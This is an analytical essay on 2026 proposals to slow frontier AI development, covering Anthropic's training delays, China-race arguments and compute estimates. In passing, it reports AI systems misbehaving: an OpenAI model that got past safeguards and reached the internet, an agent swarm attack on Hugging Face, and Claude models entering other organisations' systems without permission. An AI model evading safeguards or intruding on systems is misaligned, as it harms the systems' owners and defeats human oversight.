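On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for a law. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to a later newsletter by Parekh (2026), who summarises the principles:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they started training a frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
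- The government or licensed testers would test models, and could block internal training as well as release.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company, as supervisors do in some banks.
- Companies would wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- Companies could not train or deploy models above certain thresholds of ability unless safety and security had improved to match.

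Altman and Greg Brockman published an essay the same day. They proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, which would change over time, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Congress has not turned any of these proposals into law. What has changed so far is a handful of decisions inside two companies:

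| | What changed | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's next model | Pretraining moved from November to January at the earliest | To protect the model from theft and improve its alignment |
| New Anthropic frontier models | No general release for now | Filters against misuse must improve first |
| Anthropic's research on making models more capable | A 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for it | To slow AI's improvement of itself |
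| OpenAI's most powerful models | Training delayed in September | A model had got past safeguards and reached the internet |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI withheld it | Researchers raised safety concerns |

Anthropic's first two decisions were separate, though some headlines treated them as one. The six-week delay applies to a model that does not exist yet. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports the other decision, a pause in general releases, which has no end date.

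OpenAI slowed down after its own models caused trouble. Amodei says no incident or credible fear of one prompted Anthropic's delay, which makes it the better example of a developer choosing caution in advance. But Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission.

All these decisions are voluntary. According to Parekh, Amodei describes Anthropic's steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments. Anthropic will extend the pretraining delay if it is dissatisfied with its progress by January, but nobody else can force it to.

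The 14-day wait is also much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap to pressure from investors and competitors. If a company trained a model that advanced the frontier every 90 days, and research stopped during the wait, 14 days would make each cycle 16% longer, while 60 to 90 days would make it 67% to 100% longer. The true effects would be smaller because staff and older models would continue the research. Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time.

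Stopping general releases does little to prevent accidents inside a company. Anthropic stopped its general releases because its filters against misuse were not good enough, but the main model in the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. In November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many people at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to control them in tests.

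Some of these employees think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop. They are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. Anthropic replied, correctly, that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Keeping models internal may also make the race harder to calm, because competitors can no longer judge from products how far ahead anyone is. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such delays in seeing a rival's progress make it harder for firms to hold back together. Evaluators inside the companies could provide the missing information if the companies let them report it.

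### Three views of the race

Trump and Leavy want America to press ahead because they think winning is too important to put at risk. The best argument for this view concerns safety as well as power. If the first country to build superintelligence permanently dominates the others, a careful American programme that finishes second protects nobody. Scott Bessent has a related fear, that China could use superintelligence to disable American nuclear forces.

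This view holds only if the advantage lasts, China is seeking it, and the United States keeps control of what it builds. The evidence for the first two is mixed, and the agent incidents of 2026 count against the third. The administration has also not always acted as if every week mattered. In June, according to Parekh, it took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days, almost half the length of the delay Anthropic later chose.

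Amodei wants to slow down only as far as the American lead allows. He calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Anthropic had earlier argued that democracies already led in computing power and that their main task was to avoid squandering this advantage. Amodei therefore makes one urgency claim about China and another about safety. He reconciles them by treating the lead as time that can be used for safety, as Leopold Aschenbrenner did in 2024.

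Critics of both views think the rivalry itself is the danger. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, and that democracies need enough strength to deter an attack. But he finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He says Amodei does not explain how a small advantage in AI models becomes military domination, or why factories, energy, engineers and allies would stop mattering. Bauschard also asks how China would react if America got the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. He sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make everything else irrelevant.

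That last question, which Katzke and Futerman also raise, is a serious problem for anyone who wants to press ahead and a smaller one for Amodei, who at least proposes to spend time on control. Bauschard's view is weak because it leaves the pace of development open, so a government could accept all of it and still not know whether to allow the next large training run. His view would also look much worse if China began taking over private companies' computing power to build superintelligence, which it has shown no sign of doing.

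### Amodei's own deadline

Writing in September 2026, Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down now. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer because it increasingly helps to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second is the Hugging Face attack, which alarmed him. He worries that within 6 to 12 months (between March and September 2027) a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

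Arguments for speed hold only if a rival is close, falling behind would cause a lasting loss, the chance to act will soon be gone, and more caution would actually reduce speed. Amodei's warning should be tested on the same four points.

The danger is fairly close, in the sense that something like it has already happened. Arthur Compton and the Gaither panel had little or no intelligence about the rivals they feared, but Amodei can point to a real attack and milder incidents at several companies. His dates are much less certain, because he presents them as a worry rather than a calculation and assumes that agents will become more capable while staying about as misaligned as OpenAI's were.

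That assumption could easily be wrong. OpenAI's ordinary product controls greatly reduced such attacks in its later trials, so developers already have ways to make a swarm like this less likely. But within weeks of Amodei's essay, OpenAI disclosed that its newest model had got past the safeguards OpenAI added after the attack.

Hundreds of billions of dollars of damage would be an enormous loss but probably not a permanent one, since people could rebuild as they do after the worst natural disasters. Amodei's 6 to 12 months is a deadline for preventing a very costly accident, though he expects the possible damage to keep growing after that. Quoting it as the date by which humanity permanently loses control of AI would misrepresent it.

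His deadline is a strong argument for work that takes weeks or months, such as monitoring every test and closing security holes. Some of that work, including the monitoring that OpenAI had neglected, hardly slows development. The case for a general slowdown depends more on alignment research, which may take longer. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, and six weeks is about 6 to 12 percent of that time.

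Anthropic's steps are therefore small compared with the danger its chief executive describes. Amodei can reply that one company cannot gain two years alone, which is why he wants a law. That is reasonable, but Anthropic could still have adopted a wait longer than 14 days, since he thinks companies should wait 60 to 90.

Amodei also explains why he thinks a slowdown would be useful now, although he thought the idea made little sense in 2023. Models at that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so studying them for longer would have taught researchers little about the dangers of later systems. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can study. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff from capability teams to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others, including some of its most senior capability researchers. These moves are good evidence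 that the company intends to use the time, and they may slow it more than the 14-day wait does.

If September 2027 passes without a disaster, that will not prove Amodei wrong, since better safeguards might have prevented one. His forecast therefore needs another test. Developers could measure how far a group of agents spreads through a sealed copy of a large network, and publish how the result changes from one model to the next.

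### Can America afford to slow down?

The research organisation Forethought published the most detailed answer to the China argument, *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026). The paper assumes that pacing is good for safety and examines only what the United States would lose by it. Pacing here means running frontier AI research below its maximum speed, for instance by capping the compute companies use for it, while they keep selling and using their existing models.

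Parrack thinks people should focus on the American lead in AI compute rather than the lead in models. American models are only a few months ahead of Chinese ones, but the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, an advantage he thinks would take years to overcome. More compute lets a company run more experiments and more AI researchers at once. Research speed increases less than compute does, because some experiments must wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that a leading American company with 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart might do research 1.9 times as fast, if their models are equally capable.

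Those two numbers fit a simple rule in which research speed grows with the square root of compute. If the rule holds more generally, an American company could give up a lot of compute before it lost its advantage in speed:

| Research compute compared with the Chinese company | Compute freed for other work | Research speed compared with the Chinese company |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 times | None | 1.9 times |
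| 2 times | 43% | 1.4 times |
| Equal | 71% | Equal |

In the middle row, the American company spends more than two fifths of its research compute on safety, security or customers and still pulls further ahead.

The compute advantage would matter even if both countries' models were equally good, because America could run about nine times as many of them. Parrack also considers a case where China puts half its compute into research and America matches that amount. If China has one unit of compute, it would have half a unit left to run AI for its economy and army, and America would have 8.5, or 17 times as much. If three American companies each matched China's research separately, instead of America matching it once, the ratio would be 15. People who think AI resembles electricity should find this part of the argument especially persuasive.

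Parrack gives two further reasons why pacing may have little downside. First, accidents cause delays, and a steadier pace might avoid some of the failed training runs, forced pauses and cancelled releases that have set OpenAI back weeks or months. Second, pacing would give American companies time to protect their models from spies. Without that protection, China could erase much of the American lead overnight by copying the models. Anthropic gives a similar reason for its own delay. Fewer accidents could plausibly save time, but this is uncertain because the evidence comes mostly from OpenAI's problems over one summer, and the company might have avoided some of them just by monitoring its tests.

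Parrack raises three objections to his own argument. They are worth working through, because each could turn an affordable slowdown into a costly one.

China might pool its compute in a single project while American companies stayed separate. If the United States had nine times as much compute as China, an American company with a fifth of its country's total would have 1.8 times as much as all of China. By the square-root rule, it would do research about a third faster than China. A company with a tenth of the American total would be slightly slower than China. Pooling would therefore remove much of the American advantage, but not all of it. It would also leave China with no compute to run AI for anyone else. Such a project would be hard to hide completely, so American companies would have some warning.

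The failure of export controls is a greater threat. Suppose smuggling and legal sales cut the national advantage from 9:1 to 4:1, and the American company's advantage shrank in proportion, from 3.5:1 to about 1.6:1. The cap that had left the company 40% faster than its Chinese rival would then leave it about 6% slower. The United States has already allowed Nvidia to sell some powerful chips to China. Anyone who supports both pacing and those sales needs to explain how American companies would still have time to spare.

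The third objection is that the United States might lose its lead by accident. Parrack's figure of 1.9 assumes equally capable models on both sides. If a Chinese company found a method that made its AI researchers about twice as productive, America would no longer be faster despite its extra compute, and outsiders might not notice for months if the company kept the model to itself. The best protection is that a cap is easy to lift, because a company could move chips from serving customers back to research. This makes Parrack's kind of pacing less risky than the irreversible stop in *Racing to Ruin*, but the protection still depends on finding out about the Chinese breakthrough in time.

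The argument shows that an American slowdown need not give China the lead, as long as the compute advantage lasts and companies slow down by a limited amount. Parrack assumes, but does not show, that pacing would make AI safer. The plan also offers nothing to China, whose inferior position allows American companies to slow down without losing the lead.

### A gift to China, or containment of it

Leavy calls Amodei's plan a gift to China, but China's commerce ministry called the plan "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

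The two accusations concern different halves of the plan. On its own, a slowdown by American companies would help Chinese companies catch up. But Amodei also asked Washington to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, crack down on smuggling, and close off Chinese companies' remote access to data centres abroad, which would slow China as well. Calling the whole plan a gift ignores these restrictions, which are severe enough that Beijing objected within two days.

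The gift argument is also a poor objection to a voluntary delay by a single company, though it is a fair one to a rule covering every American company. According to Parekh, Amodei puts the usual gap between American companies at a few months at most, and their usual lead over China at no more than six to twelve months. If every American company delayed by six weeks, they would use up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China. If Anthropic delays alone, OpenAI and Google can carry on, and the country loses very little. Anthropic itself risks much more, since six weeks could be half its lead over an American rival.

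Even a common rule might shrink the American lead by less than the length of the delay. If Martin Chorzempa is right that Chinese companies see themselves as fast followers, they would have less to copy when American progress slowed. They would still catch up somewhat, because a slower leader is easier to follow.

Chinese commentators have better evidence for their complaint. Xiang Ligang, who writes about technology policy, told the state-run *Global Times* that Amodei accepts that pacing will eventually require cooperation with China while openly trying to widen the American lead. His description of the essay is accurate. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models, so it has a commercial reason to want Chinese developers restricted. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen, argued that once people say AI will decide national security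 and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" as well as a business.

They also had their own reasons to object. China wants the chips, and the ministry treated an executive's personal essay as if it were American policy, although Trump had rejected it. Amodei could add that America can slow down only because of export controls, and Parrack's numbers support that claim.

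Loosening the controls would make a slowdown riskier for the United States, while keeping them gives China little reason to join one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts the controls and thinks America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions anyway. That is probably right for a delay of a few months, but a slowdown of several years would need Chinese agreement, because the compute advantage may not last that long. China is unlikely to agree to a plan that openly seeks to keep it at a permanent disadvantage. Sharing incident reports and safety methods would be an easier start, since neither side would have to give up its position.

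### The race to the top

Anthropic has long justified building frontier AI with what Amodei calls a "race to the top". He says this means showing that careful practices are possible and using something like market pressure to make other companies adopt them, rather than rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

Amodei's main example is recruitment. Many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was why. After a few candidates do so, he says, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

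Amodei admits "a real tension here". A leading company can influence others more, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He believes Anthropic's record justifies the strategy, and says the company has often given up revenue or a large part of its lead for its mission. In a footnote he concedes that the race to the top also works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead.

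Mowshowitz bases his objection on those admissions. He argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to lead the race to the top, and so encourages other companies to compete in both races. He considers this a bad tradeoff if the "top" is still far too dangerous, as he thinks it is, and especially if Anthropic could do much of the same good from second place. He is also a little wary of the recruitment example, because candidates may exaggerate how much a practice matters to them if they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

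The autumn of 2026 offers some evidence for Amodei's view. On 12 September he promised to let outside evaluators into Anthropic. Altman made a similar promise that month, and the White House accord then called for outside evaluation at every company that signed. It is hard to know how much credit Anthropic deserves, since OpenAI was under pressure from its own incidents and METR had already been inside OpenAI. Letting evaluators in is also easy to copy. A much better test would be whether another developer copies the 14-day wait or the delay in pretraining, and there is no sign so far that any has.

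Coxon's resignation is evidence on the other side. A strategy that works through employees' preferences should do best at the company they consider most responsible, but Coxon had worked for both Anthropic and OpenAI and thought neither was responsible enough. One person's judgement does not settle the matter, but the employees' letter and their fears about unreleased models suggest that others were worried too.

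Sacks sees these proposals as self-interested. In August he said that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences and have a reputation for slowness (Kahn, 2026). In December he called the November proposals "regulatory capture", meaning rules that an industry shapes for its own benefit (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026).

This argument has some merit. A slowdown that applies equally to everyone tends to preserve the developers' ranking, and Anthropic was at or near the front when Amodei proposed one. He says coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". In the Armstrong model, a leader who did not have to fear being overtaken could take much more care over safety, so the same rule could protect both the public and Anthropic's profits.

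Other parts of the plan would hurt the leader. Companies far behind the frontier would be exempt, whereas rules written to keep competitors out usually burden small firms most. Only a model significantly better than existing ones would trigger the waiting period, so the leading company would wait while others caught up. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. A company trying to capture its regulator would normally ask for the opposite. Anthropic has been less consistent in private. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that a draft bill the company circulated in Congress would have overridden some state laws, and that after Politico published the text, the company said it would rewrite it.

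Anthropic's stock rose on news of the delay, eleven days after the company first sold shares to the public, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Parekh puts the rise at about 8% in early trading. Sacks could read this as proof that the plan is good for Anthropic. It could also mean that investors expected six weeks to cost little, or that they worry about accidents too. One morning's trading in a new and volatile stock isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, but it weakens the claim that shareholders would punish any company that slowed down. Shareholders have not yet had to react to a delay of 60 or 90 days while a competitor kept going.
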